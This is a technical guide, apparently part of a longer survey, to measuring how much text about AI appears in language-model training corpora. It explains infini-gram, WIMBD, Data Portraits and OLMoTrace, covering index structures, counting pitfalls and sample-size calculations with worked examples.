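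Here *k* is the number of times the phrase appears in the document that a sampled match comes from. The formula works because a document with *k* occurrences contributes *k* terms of 1/*k*, which add to one. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled matches come from documents with one occurrence and 40 from documents with four. The average of 1/*k* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ¼ = 0.7, so 10,000 occurrences would correspond to about 7,000 documents. WIMBD, another search system, can count documents directly.

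Small differences in capitalization or punctuation can also cause large counting errors. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a separate count for each spelling of phrases that chatbots use about themselves. In Dolma 1.7, "As an AI language model" occurs 544 times with a capital "As" and 198 times with a lower-case "as", so a search for only the lower-case version would miss almost three quarters of the total. "I don't have feelings" occurs 4,114 times with one style of apostrophe and 3,197 times with the other.

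Punctuation has the same effect. Liu and colleagues mention that "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" appears 42 times in one of their corpora, always followed by "Approach". These are references to a well-known textbook, but its title normally has a colon where the query has a comma, so the search finds only the references written with a comma.

Infini-gram finds only matches that line up with token boundaries, so it can undercount a phrase. The Llama 2 tokenizer, which 11 of the 13 indexes use, has one token for "As" after a space and another for "As" after a line break or an opening quotation mark. Infini-gram encodes the query "As an AI language model" with the first token, so it misses the phrase at the start of a new paragraph or a quotation, where pages that reproduce a chatbot's answer are likely to have it. The API also accepts token IDs instead of text, so a user can search for the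 other version and add the two counts.

Duplicate documents raise a phrase's count. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that over 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates. The copies belong in a count of what a model saw in training, but they inflate an estimate of how many people wrote the phrase.

An exact match also doesn't identify the speaker. "I don't have feelings" occurs 903 times in the Pile, which predates ChatGPT. A few of the speakers may be fictional robots, but most are probably people discussing romantic feelings. Longer phrases are usually less ambiguous, but they miss more of the relevant text.

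### infini-gram mini

An index of 7 bytes per token becomes expensive to store for larger collections. Xu and colleagues built infini-gram mini, which saves space by replacing the suffix array with an FM-index, a compressed relative that biologists often use to search genetic sequences.

The FM-index sorts the suffixes of a text and records what comes immediately before each one. For "the AI said the AI is", the record is "the", "the", "AI", "AI", "said" and, for the suffix that starts the whole text, nothing. A search works backwards from the end of the phrase. To count "the AI", it starts with the suffixes that begin with "AI", which are at places 0 and 1 in the sorted order. The record has "the" at both places, so the phrase occurs twice.

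To extend the search to "said the AI", the program must find the suffixes that begin with "the AI". It can calculate their places, which are 4 and 5, because the copies of "the" in the record are in the same order as the suffixes that begin with "the". The record has "said" at place 4 and nothing at place 5, so "said the AI" occurs once.

The real index does this with bytes rather than words. In English text, one byte is usually one letter, space or punctuation mark. Common bytes get short codes, so a byte takes about 2.1 bits on average instead of 8, and the record shrinks to 26% of the size of the text. A program can reconstruct the text from the record, so the index doesn't need to store a separate copy. To locate matches quickly, the index also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of a reverse lookup table. These entries bring the index to about 44% of the size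 of the text. The compressed index of DCLM-Baseline takes up 7.5 terabytes, while infini-gram's index, at 7 bytes per token, should take up about 30.

| Corpus | Text | Index | Build time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, training set | 1.3 TB | 0.6 TB | 1.3 days |
| DCLM-Baseline | 16.7 TB | 7.5 TB | 12.6 days |
| Three Common Crawl snapshots, January to March 2025 | 27.6 TB | 12.1 TB | 36.0 days |
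| Four Common Crawl snapshots, April to July 2025 | 37.4 TB | 16.8 TB | 48.9 days |

Xu and colleagues report the figures for the Pile, DCLM-Baseline and the snapshots up to March. The figures for later snapshots come from *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a dissertation by one of the creators of both systems. Xu and colleagues estimate that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take one machine 1,200 days to index, or 1,500 machines 19 hours.

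The snapshots from 2025 are the main reason to use infini-gram mini for counting text about AI. They are the only text in either system's list of corpora from well after chatbots came into everyday use, and unlike DCLM-Baseline, they are unfiltered.

Searching bytes instead of tokens avoids the problem with line breaks and quotation marks, but a search for "AI" then also matches all-caps words such as "AIR", "MAIN" and "CAMPAIGN". Putting a space on each side of the query prevents this but misses "AI" before a comma or a full stop. Searches are still case-sensitive, and AND queries are impractical because locating each match takes too long. Counting a 20-byte phrase in DCLM-Baseline took 0.87 seconds on average in Xu and colleagues' tests, and retrieving 3,000 bytes of a document took about 4.5 seconds.

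This index has no tokens, so the natural unit for comparing corpora is occurrences per terabyte. The sample queries in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* return 3,202,538 occurrences of "University of Washington" in DCLM and 893,632 in the first snapshot of 2025, a factor of 3.6. Per terabyte, the counts are about 192,000 for DCLM and 98,000 for the snapshot, a factor of 2. DCLM-Baseline's quality filter may explain some of the remaining difference, since pages that mention universities probably score well on it.

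### "As an AI language model"

Šekrst investigated where chatbots' statements about their own consciousness come from, particularly the stock denial that begins "As an AI language model, I don't have". She used infini-gram to search the Pile and Dolma 1.7 for such phrases. She also counted the same phrases in two post-training datasets for OLMo 2: the supervised fine-tuning mixture (example conversations) and the preference data (pairs of better and worse answers).

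For the two large corpora, she searched for each phrase with and without an initial capital, and with both kinds of apostrophe if it had one, then added the counts and divided the total by the number of tokens in the index. "As an AI language model" occurs 544 + 198 = 742 times in Dolma 1.7, which has 2,604.6 billion tokens, a rate of 0.28 per billion. For the post-training datasets, she used an ordinary text search and estimated the number of tokens by assuming four characters per token, which gave 0.652 billion for the fine-tuning mixture and 0.528 billion for the preference data.

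| Phrase, per billion tokens | The Pile | Dolma 1.7 | Fine-tuning mixture | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

Raw counts greatly understate how much more common "As an AI language model" is in the fine-tuning mixture than in Dolma. The phrase occurs 1,737 times in the mixture and 742 times in Dolma, a ratio of 2.3. Because Dolma is about 4,000 times as large, the phrase's rate is more than 9,000 times as high in the mixture.

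Token boundaries could affect the searches of the Pile and Dolma but not the text searches, so the counts for those two corpora are probably too low. The assumption of four characters per token could also be off. Šekrst calculates that values from 3.6 to 4.4 would put the fine-tuning rate between 2,398 and 2,931. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap. The count for the preference data includes rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so the high rate there shows that the phrase was common, not that training rewarded it.

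Dolma 1.7 is also only a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, as Šekrst acknowledges. But infini-gram has an index of the actual mixture, OLMo-mix-1124, and repeating the count there would take a few seconds.

The models' behaviour fits the counts. OLMo 2 did not pick up the stock denial from web pages during pretraining, although Šekrst had expected it to. She gave the smallest version, with about a billion parameters, the words "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. At the end of the main pretraining stage, "feelings" had a share of 0.1% and "access" had almost all of the rest, since people much more often say they don't have access. After supervised fine-tuning, the share for "feelings" was 25%.

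This result concerns a single formula in a small model, and it doesn't show that pretraining text about AI has little effect. The base model wrote about chatbots in the third person in 29% of its continuations. It rarely spoke as an AI, and 74% of the cases where it did came from prompts that asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. Šekrst concludes that pretraining data mainly describes talking machines, while post-training data is written in the voice of one. Tice and colleagues were concerned with these descriptions, and a search for "as an AI language model" finds almost none of them.

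### How much of a gap is corpus size

Šekrst also counted a few phrases that report what a chatbot or an AI said, such as "the chatbot replied" and "the AI responded". These come closer to depictions of AI behaviour. They are about 1.5 times as frequent in Dolma 1.7 as in the Pile, at 0.54 and 0.36 per billion tokens. The raw counts differ about tenfold (1,415 and 138), mostly because Dolma has 6.8 times as many tokens.

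Even that increase may have little to do with AI. The rate of "I don't have time" is 1.6 times as high in Dolma as in the Pile, and that of "I don't have money" is 1.9 times as high. Conversational phrases of all kinds are probably rarer in the Pile because scientific papers make up a larger share of it.

The total also combines two patterns. "The AI responded" accounts for 112 of the 138 occurrences in the Pile, and its rate is about the same in both corpora, at 0.29 per billion in the Pile and 0.28 in Dolma. Phrases containing "chatbot" occur 26 times in the Pile and 683 times in Dolma. Their rate rises from 0.07 to 0.26 per billion, a nearly fourfold increase that is larger than for any of the unrelated phrases. More than half of the 683 are "asked the chatbot", which occurs 404 times in Dolma and three times in the Pile. A single long transcript or many copies of one news story could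 account for this, and retrieving the 404 matches would show whether either does.

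## Counting whole documents with WIMBD

Infini-gram users have to retrieve a phrase's matches to find out how many documents contain it. A tool that indexes documents gives the number directly. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) describes one such tool, WIMBD. Its search component looks words up in an index, and its count component reads through a whole corpus. Elazar and colleagues applied it to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes, including the Pile, RedPajama-V1 and C4.

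### How an inverted index works

An inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it, much like the index at the back of a book. Take a corpus of three documents:

1. The dangerous robot escaped
2. A robot vacuum is not dangerous
3. Dangerous roads and dangerous weather

To build the index, a program reads each document once. For every word it finds, it adds the document's number and the word's position to that word's list. These are four of the resulting lists.

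| Word | Documents and positions |
|---|---|
| dangerous | 1 (2nd word), 2 (6th), 3 (1st and 4th) |
| escaped | 1 (4th) |
| robot | 1 (3rd), 2 (2nd) |
| vacuum | 2 (3rd) |

The list for "dangerous" has three documents and four positions, so its document count is 3 and its occurrence count is 4.

To find documents with both "robot" and "dangerous", the program compares the two lists and keeps the numbers in both, which are 1 and 2. Document 2 matches even though its robot is harmless. A search for the phrase "dangerous robot" starts with the same two documents and then checks the word positions. "Robot" comes directly after "dangerous" in document 1 but four words before it in document 2, so the phrase has a document count of 1.

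### Queries in Elasticsearch

WIMBD's indexes run on the search engine Elasticsearch, which by default lowercases all words and drops most punctuation. The Allen Institute for AI used this default for a separate C4 search site, where it warns users that they can't search for punctuation. WIMBD's indexes probably work the same way.

This solves some of infini-gram's problems with spelling. One query finds "As an AI language model" whether or not "As" is capitalized, and the textbook title *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* matches with either a colon or a comma. But a search for "AI" also finds documents that mention the artist Ai Weiwei, and it misses "A.I.", which the default settings store as a different word. "Robot" doesn't match "robots" either, and the two styles of apostrophe in "don't" still need separate searches.

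Users write queries in a structured format. *How to use Elastic Search*, a guide that comes with the WIMBD code, gives examples for single words. The same format can ask for C4 documents that contain both "robot" and "dangerous":

```
{"query": {"bool": {
   "must": [{"match": {"text": "robot"}},
            {"match": {"text": "dangerous"}}],
   "filter": {"term": {"subset": "en"}}}}}
```

The filter is necessary because the C4 index combines three overlapping versions of the corpus. The index has about 1.07 billion documents, while the standard English version has 365 million.

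Two of Elasticsearch's defaults can produce wrong counts. A `match` query for several words finds documents that contain any of them, so a `match` for "artificial intelligence" would include pages about artificial turf. A `match_phrase` query finds only documents that contain the whole phrase. Recent versions of Elasticsearch also stop counting at 10,000 results unless the user requests the exact total. WIMBD's Python package has a function that counts the documents containing any or all of a list of phrases.

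### Which corpora are searchable

Elazar and colleagues counted all ten corpora but indexed only some of them. The code's README gives the number as five. The project's other documentation lists six, plus the abstracts of a seventh, probably because the team added indexes over time. Outsiders can use even fewer, because the Allen Institute for AI cannot give them access to the Pile or LAION for legal reasons, according to its *Corpora* page.

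| Corpus | Content | Documents | Search index | Access offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web pages | 365 million | Yes | Yes |
| OpenWebText | Web pages | 8 million | Yes | Yes |
| RedPajama-V1 | Mostly web pages | 930 million | Yes | Yes |
| The Pile | Mixed | 211 million | Yes | No |
| LAION-2B-en | Image captions | 2.3 billion | Yes | No |
| OSCAR | Web pages | 432 million | Yes | Not listed |
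| S2ORC | Academic papers | 11 million | Abstracts only | Not listed |
| mC4-en | Web pages | 3.9 billion | No | – |
| peS2o | Academic papers | 8 million | No | – |
| The Stack | Computer code | 545 million | No | – |

The institute also offers access to an index of Dolma 1.5, which is not one of the ten corpora. Its counts may differ from infini-gram's counts for Dolma 1.7. There is no index of DCLM, FineWeb or Dolma 3.

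New users have to fill in a form to request an individual key, and need a little Python to use it. Anyone can install the counting tools and run them on downloaded files without a key.

Development of the code seems to have stopped or nearly stopped. The Allen Institute for AI had released version 0.3.0 of the command-line tool by November 2024, and that was still the latest version in June 2026. The counting code can keep working for years without updates, but the search service needs servers that someone has to pay for, so it would be wise to get a key and run a test query before planning a study around the service.

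### Counting with map-reduce

The count part of WIMBD uses map-reduce and needs no index. Map-reduce divides a corpus into parts, applies the same operation to each part (the map step) and combines the results (the reduce step). The parts don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them at once.

A researcher might want to know how many documents come from websites about AI. For each file, the map step extracts the domain from each document's web address and counts the documents per domain. One file might have 3 documents from lesswrong.com and 1 from openai.com, and another might have 2 from lesswrong.com. The reduce step adds these counts to get 5 for lesswrong.com and 1 for openai.com. Adding up the documents' lengths in tokens, instead of counting documents, gives the number of tokens per domain.

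The same method can run a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, over every document. This Python function is a simple map step for text about AI:

```python
import re
from collections import Counter

AI = re.compile(r"\bAI\b|[Aa]rtificial [Ii]ntelligence|[Cc]hatbot")

def count_file(documents):
    total = Counter()
    for doc in documents:
        hits = len(AI.findall(doc["text"]))
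        words = len(doc["text"].split())
        total.update(docs=1, words=words)
        if hits:
            total.update(ai_docs=1, ai_hits=hits, ai_words=words)
    return total
```

The reduce step is `sum(results, Counter())`. One pass gives the occurrence count, the document count and the token share, using words in place of tokens. The pattern can match "AI" case-sensitively and ignore case for everything else, which neither infini-gram nor a default Elasticsearch index allows in a single query.

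Scanning a whole corpus can be inexpensive. Elazar and colleagues searched all of C4 for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in about 25 minutes, for about $4, on a rented machine with 224 processors. FineWeb has roughly 100 times as many tokens, so a similar search should take about 40 hours and cost about $400. It is harder to get some 60 terabytes of text onto a machine that can read it fast enough.

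Raw match counts can be misleading. Elazar and colleagues' phone-number pattern had 505 million matches in The Stack and 75 million in RedPajama. When they checked 100 matches from each, 9 were real phone numbers in The Stack and 94 in RedPajama. Applying these rates reverses the order, giving about 45 million phone numbers in The Stack and 70 million in RedPajama. The Stack is a dataset of computer code, which is full of long numbers that look like phone numbers. Code could also produce false matches for a pattern meant to find text about AI, since programmers use names like "agent" and "transformer" for many other things. Elazar and colleagues did not measure recall, so the corrected figures leave out any phone numbers that the pattern missed.

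Word lists can also undercount when a corpus has already been filtered with a similar list. In WIMBD's analysis of toxic language, a list of offensive terms flagged 0.01% of the documents in C4, while a trained classifier flagged 5.75%. Part of the gap may be false alarms, since the classifier counted a document if it flagged even one sentence. But C4's makers had already used a list of bad words to remove pages, so another list was bound to find very little. Likewise, a keyword count on the corpus that Tice and colleagues filtered would find almost no text about AI, even if their keywords had missed some.

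### What the corpora contain

Several of the paper's sixteen analyses are relevant to counting text about AI. The table shows their results for four corpora. The fourth column gives the number of documents left after keeping one copy of each. That number and the mean lengths are calculated from the published totals.

| Corpus | Documents | Share with an exact copy | Distinct documents | Median tokens | Mean tokens |
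|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million | 0% | 365 million | 227 | 421 |
| OSCAR | 432 million | 38% | 287 million | 423 | 1,103 |
| The Pile | 211 million | 66% | 137 million | 361 | 1,357 |
| RedPajama-V1 | 930 million | 49% | 690 million | 514 | 1,100 |

#### Duplicates

Elazar and colleagues calculated a fingerprint from each document's text and treated documents with the same fingerprint as duplicates. In RedPajama, 49% of documents have at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus, but removing the extra copies would shrink the corpus by only 26%. For the Pile, the figures are 66% and 35%.

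Duplicates can change the share of text about AI even when none of that text is duplicated. If 1% of the Pile's distinct documents were about AI and each appeared once, they would make up only 0.65% of the Pile as released, because all the duplicates would be copies of other documents.

Copies of one document can outnumber all the documents in a rare category. The most common document in RedPajama is a near-empty botanical record citing the International Plant Names Index. Its 213,922 copies make up 0.023% of the corpus. If depictions of scheming AIs made up 0.01% of documents, this record would be more than twice as common.

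#### Template text

The paper's abstract reports a high prevalence of "synthetic" content. The examples are pages that ordinary software produced from templates, not text written by language models. C4 has pages from a reverse phone lookup site that differ only in the phone number, and pages that rearrange the same keywords, probably to appear in search results. RedPajama has placeholder pages for former pupils of various schools.

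A search for exact copies misses these pages because each is slightly different. If every page on a job site has a "machine learning" link in its menu, a keyword search could count thousands of adverts for nurses and drivers as documents that mention AI.

Elazar and colleagues found such pages by plotting document lengths, since pages from one template often have exactly the same length. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are mathematics exercises that the dataset's makers had cut to exactly 8,194 characters. A researcher can plot the lengths of the documents a search has flagged and read a few from any unusually common length.

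#### Document length

In all four corpora, the mean document length is well above the median, so a small number of long documents contain a large part of the text. The longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama is an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences. It has 28 million tokens, about the same as 78,000 Pile documents of median length combined. It almost certainly mentions AI, so all 28 million tokens would count toward the token share.

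The encyclopedia comes from Books3, which is no longer in RedPajama-V1, so Elazar and colleagues evidently worked with an earlier copy. A search for AI characters in their RedPajama index may therefore return modern novels that aren't in the current release.

#### Domains

Only five of the ten corpora (C4, mC4-en, OSCAR, LAION and RedPajama) record web addresses, so nobody can count AI websites in the Pile this way. Even in those five, a list of well-known AI sites will capture only part of the relevant text. C4's documents come from 15.7 million domains. Half of these have fewer than 1,000 tokens each, and none supplies as much as 0.05% of the corpus. Much of C4's writing about AI is probably on news sites, company pages and personal blogs that no such list would include.

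Domain counts for RedPajama may miss most of the corpus. RedPajama has more than six times as many tokens as C4, but almost exactly the same number of domains and the same median number of tokens per domain. A possible explanation is that the pages from C4, one of RedPajama's sources, are the only ordinary web pages in RedPajama with a recorded address.

In RedPajama, arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of tokens, according to Elazar and colleagues' ranking. They describe this as a share of documents, but that would be over 110 million papers, and arXiv has only a few million. Because papers are long and many on arXiv are about machine learning, the site could supply a lot of the dataset's AI-related text when measured in tokens but hardly any when measured in documents.

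### Inverted index or suffix array

infini-gram's suffix array and WIMBD's inverted index answer different questions well.

| | infini-gram | WIMBD search |
|---|---|---|
| Counts directly | Occurrences | Documents |
| Typical time for a query | 20 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |
| Index size for C4 | 1.4 terabytes | Probably similar |
| Upper and lower case | Different | The same, by default |
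| Two terms combined | At most 1,000 tokens apart, sometimes an estimate | Anywhere in the document, exact |

The WIMBD time is an average from a run in which Elazar and colleagues searched C4 for 500 test questions in 48 seconds. An inverted index takes longer to find phrases made of common words. To find "the AI", it has to go through the list for "the", which includes nearly every English document, while a suffix array handles the phrase like any other.

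Elazar and colleagues say that building an index can take a few days and that keeping it running is expensive, because Elasticsearch was not designed for corpora this large. They don't give the size of their indexes, but another inverted index of C4 takes up 1.3 terabytes, about the same as infini-gram's at 7 bytes per token.

WIMBD is the better choice for counting documents that mention two terms, such as "Skynet" and "artificial intelligence". But the longer a document is, the weaker the evidence that two words in it are connected. The 28-million-token encyclopedia probably contains "robot" and "dangerous" in unrelated articles. A researcher looking for depictions of dangerous robots could set a maximum document length, or use Elasticsearch to find the two words within a certain distance of each other.

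### Scanning a random sample

Most researchers won't want to download tens of terabytes to search a corpus that has no index. They can instead download a random sample of documents and search those. Elazar and colleagues also sampled documents where a full count was impractical. They used 10,000 documents per corpus to estimate when documents were written, and 100,000 to estimate where web pages were hosted.

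The sample size needed depends on how rare the category is. If a random sample should contain *k* matching documents on average, the actual number will typically differ from *k* by about √*k*. With 400 expected matches, the typical error is 20, or 5%, and about 95 samples in 100 will be within 10% of the true share. The sample therefore needs about

*n* = 400 / *p*

documents, where *p* is the share of the corpus that matches. The text sizes in the table assume 5.7 kilobytes per document, the average in DCLM-Baseline.

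| Share of documents | Sample for a 10% margin | Text to download | Expected matches in 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40,000 documents | 0.2 gigabytes | 100 |
| 0.01% | 4 million documents | 23 gigabytes | 1 |

Both samples fit on a laptop. A margin of 20% requires only 100 expected matches, so a quarter as many documents would be enough. But a sample of 10,000, like the one used for dates, is too small for a category that makes up 0.01% of documents. It would contain no matches about 37% of the time, although DCLM-Baseline as a whole would have about 295,000. These margins cover only sampling error, not errors from documents that the search wrongly flags or misses.

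The calculation also assumes that each document is drawn independently. Downloading a few whole files violates this assumption because documents in the same file may come from the same crawl or even the same website. Taking a few documents from each of many randomly chosen files is better.

If that is impractical, a researcher can estimate the actual error from how much the share varies between files. Suppose the researcher downloads 100 files of 40,000 documents each and finds an average share of 0.01%, or 4 matches per file. If the documents were in random order, the share would vary between files with a standard deviation of about 0.005 percentage points. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.0005 points, or 5% of the average share, as before. If the standard deviation is instead 0.012 points, the standard error is 12% of the average share, and the researcher needs nearly six times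 as many files to get back to 5%.

Estimating token shares requires larger samples than estimating document shares, because a few long documents can dominate the token total. A random sample of 40,000 documents from the Pile has about 54 million tokens on average. If it happened to include the encyclopedia, which is unlikely, that one document would make up about a third of the sample's text, and the estimated token share of documents that mention AI would jump. Reporting the share with and without the longest documents makes this easy to spot.

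## Checking whether a particular text is in a corpus: Data Portraits

Anyone who suspects that models learn about AI from famous stories can start by checking whether those stories are in a corpus. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) describes a tool for this called a Data Portrait, a compact record of a corpus that people can use only to check whether a piece of text was in it. The portrait of the Pile takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the size of the text. An infini-gram index of the Pile, at 7 bytes per token, should be about 100 times as large as the portrait.

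### How a Bloom filter works

The portrait is a Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom devised in 1970. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. The program treats each number as a position in the row and sets the bit there to 1. To test a string later, it calculates the positions again and looks at the bits. If any of them is 0, the program never stored the string, but if they are all 1, it probably did.

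A small example filter has ten bits, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions. Storing "robot" sets bits 2 and 7, and storing "cyborg" sets bits 4 and 7. Three tests then give these results.

| String tested | Positions | Bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "robot" | 2 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Present (correct) |
| "android" | 2 and 5 | 1 and 0 | Absent (correct) |
| "gardener" | 2 and 4 | 1 and 1 | Present (wrong) |

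The result for "gardener" is a false positive, because "robot" set one of its bits and "cyborg" set the other. False negatives are impossible because a stored string always has all its bits set.

The false-positive rate depends on the number of bits *m*, the number of hash functions *k* and the number of stored strings *n*. Storing all the strings sets a random bit *kn* times. A particular bit escapes each time with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so it is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/*m*)^(*kn*), which is very close to e^(−*kn*/*m*). A string that is not in the filter produces a false positive only if all *k* of its bits are 1. The probability of that is

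(1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*

With 10 bits per string and 7 hash functions, *kn*/*m* is 0.7 and e^(−0.7) is about 0.497. Just over half of the bits are therefore 1, and the false-positive rate is 0.503⁷, or about 0.8%. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per string, which gave a rate of 0.1%. Another 9 gigabytes would have lowered the rate to 0.01%.

### Looking up longer passages

Marone and Van Durme's filter stores strings of 50 characters, or about eight words. Strings of this length are quite distinctive. In a large part of the Pile, only about 1.6% of them also appeared elsewhere, compared with 79% of 10-character strings.

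Marone and Van Durme cut each document into consecutive pieces of 50 characters and store only those in the filter. Storing the 50-character string that starts at every position would make the filter about fifty times as large, roughly the size of the Pile itself. Using only consecutive pieces complicates the lookup, however, because the passage being checked rarely starts where a piece starts.

The problem is easier to see with pieces of four letters. The document "therobotliedtous" becomes "ther", "obot", "lied" and "tous". To look up "robotliedto", the program tests every run of four letters in it, starting with "robo", "obot" and "botl". Two of the eight runs, "obot" and "lied", match. They start four letters apart, as neighbouring pieces of a document would, so the program joins them into a chain, "obotlied". It cannot confirm the "r" at the start or the "to" at the end.

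A search for "botlie" finds nothing, even though the document contains it, because those six letters don't include a whole piece. Any seven consecutive letters of the document would. With pieces of 50 characters, a passage needs at least 99 characters to guarantee a match, and one with fewer than 50 cannot match. HAL 9000's line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." has 44 characters, so this tool cannot find it. A copied passage of *N* characters, where *N* is at least 50, produces (*N* − 49)/50 matches on average.

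Looking for chains of matches also makes false positives less of a problem. A new text of 10,000 characters contains 9,951 overlapping strings of 50 characters, and at a false positive rate of 0.1%, about ten of them would match by chance, so one match is weak evidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that two given strings both match falsely is one in a million, and for three strings it is one in a billion. The text would then have about a 1% chance of containing a false chain of two matches and about a 0.001% chance of containing one of three.

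Marone and Van Durme tested this on paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, three years after the Pile's text ends. They measured a false-positive rate of 0.07% and found no chains. A few strings, such as the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, matched because they were in the Pile. In a mixed set of Pile passages and *Times* paragraphs, they classified a text as present if its longest chain covered more than 90% of it, and got every case right. The lookup took 0.015 seconds per text, against 11 seconds for an equally accurate method that used a conventional search engine. The test was easy, though, because every text was either an exact copy or completely new.

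A chain does not strictly prove that the pieces were in that order. In the four-letter example, "liedther" would also produce a chain. With 50-character pieces, a misleading chain is very unlikely unless someone creates it on purpose.

### Why a portrait cannot count

Setting a bit that is already 1 changes nothing, so forty identical copies of a story produce the same filter as one copy. The filter also doesn't record which document set a bit, so a chain could come from a novel or from a review that quotes it. Nobody can check by reading the surrounding passage, because the filter contains no text. Counting occurrences requires a tool like infini-gram, and counting documents requires one like WIMBD.

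A counting Bloom filter replaces each bit with a small counter, so it can estimate how often a string was stored. It takes several times as much space and still holds no information about documents. Marone and Van Durme mention counting only as future work.

Because a portrait doesn't contain the text, people can share one even when they are not allowed to share the corpus. Cutting documents into pieces that don't overlap makes it harder to recover the text. If the filter stored a string starting at every position, an attacker who knew one string could rebuild the document by guessing one character at a time. With pieces that don't overlap, the attacker has to guess the next 50 characters at once. Marone and Van Durme point out that even a company with a secret corpus could publish a portrait of it.

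### Testing a list of stories and essays

The website for Marone and Van Durme's *Data Portraits* lists portraits of three datasets: the Pile, The Stack and The Stack V2. The last two consist mainly of code, so only the Pile is very useful for finding AI stories and risk essays. Its modern novels make it a good corpus for the stories, though its text ends in 2020. The software is public, so a researcher could make a portrait of a newer corpus. Making the Pile's portrait took about 12 hours on one machine with 40 processors.

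The result depends heavily on the form in which a work appears in the corpus. The table shows the expected results of looking up a 20,000-character story. These figures exclude about 20 isolated matches that would occur by chance.

| What the corpus contains | Matches | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| The whole story | 399 | 399 |
| The whole story, with one letter changed in every 200 | 300 | 3 |
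| An excerpt of 1,000 characters | 19 | 19 |
| A quotation of 80 characters | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| A translation or a summary | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows the risk of relying on the longest chain. Light editing breaks only a quarter of the pieces, but the longest chain falls to 150 characters, less than 1% of the story, so the 90% rule would count the story as absent. The share of expected matches is a better measure here, because 300 out of 399 is clearly not chance. But if an editor changed something in every piece, only chance matches would remain.

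Small formatting differences can cause this. The portrait ignores differences in spacing but not in punctuation, so if a story has curly quotation marks and the corpus copy has straight ones, most of the dialogue may not match. Marone and Van Durme had a related problem when they searched for test documents from a machine-translation competition. They had to rebuild each document by joining its lines, which did not restore the paragraph breaks, so the overlaps they found are lower bounds. For one document that the Pile contains in full, the longest chain was only 300 characters.

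A search for Čapek's *R.U.R.* in Czech will not find an English version, and a search with one English translation will find another only where the two share at least 50 consecutive characters. Film plots are also hard to find because people usually retell them in their own words, so a corpus could contain thousands of accounts of Skynet's revolt without one line of the *Terminator* screenplay.

Short, famous passages cause the opposite error. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics has 95 characters and is quoted widely on the web, so a match for it would not show that *I, Robot* is in the corpus. It is safer to look up several obscure passages of a few hundred characters from different parts of a book. The test should also include some texts known to be in the corpus and some written after its cutoff date, to show what results the same procedure gives for texts that are present and absent.

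Data Portraits can check long lists of texts quickly. Marone and Van Durme checked 136,000 short texts from several test datasets in 16.5 seconds. For each dataset, they compared the longest chains with the number of matches they would expect if every text were in the Pile. The chains came to 40% of that number for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and about 4% for summaries of Reddit posts.

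When a corpus also has a full search index, the portrait is most useful for a first pass. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a code-writing model, recommends this order. A plug-in checks the model's output against a 26-gigabyte portrait of its training code, and users can then look up any matches in the index to find their source. A researcher with a thousand AI stories could screen them all with the Pile's portrait, then use infini-gram to count and read the matching passages.

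Checking a list of works about AI shows how many of them are in a corpus, but it gives only a lower bound on the share of the corpus that is about AI. Suppose that 120 of 200 listed works are in the Pile and contain 12 million tokens altogether. They would make up about 0.003% of the Pile's 383 billion tokens. The full share of text about AI is probably much higher, because the list leaves out every forum post, news story and obscure novel.

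The list is more useful for checking another tool's recall. A keyword search for depictions of AI should flag nearly all of the 120 works, and any it misses may suggest terms to add. But the search will probably find a larger share of these works than of the rest of the category, because a celebrated robot novel is easier to recognise than a passing remark in a blog comment.

### Starting from a model's output

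A Data Portrait is useful only to someone who already knows which text to look for. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a tool that takes a response from one of Ai2's OLMo models and finds passages in it that also appear word for word in the model's training data. The search covers pretraining, midtraining and post-training data.

OLMoTrace uses an infini-gram index to find the longest match that begins at each word in the response. Each match takes only one search of the suffix array, even if the corpus does not contain the rest of the response. In the six-word corpus "the AI said the AI is", a search for "AI said no" ends between the suffixes "AI is" and "AI said the AI is". Sorting puts the suffixes with the most similar beginnings next to each other, so the longest match must be with one of these two, and here it is "AI said", from the second.

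A match cannot extend past the end of a sentence, and OLMoTrace drops any match that lies inside a longer one. To select unusual wording, it then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. A match of six tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the training data has a product of 10⁻³⁰, so it ranks ahead of a match of ten tokens that each make up one in 100, which has a product of 10⁻²⁰. OLMoTrace keeps one match for every 20 tokens in the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the response. The search takes about 4.5 seconds.

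Ai2's *Going beyond open data* reports that the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same claim in post-training examples, a likely source that a count of pretraining text would have missed. Ai2 removed statements of this kind from the 32-billion-parameter model's post-training data.

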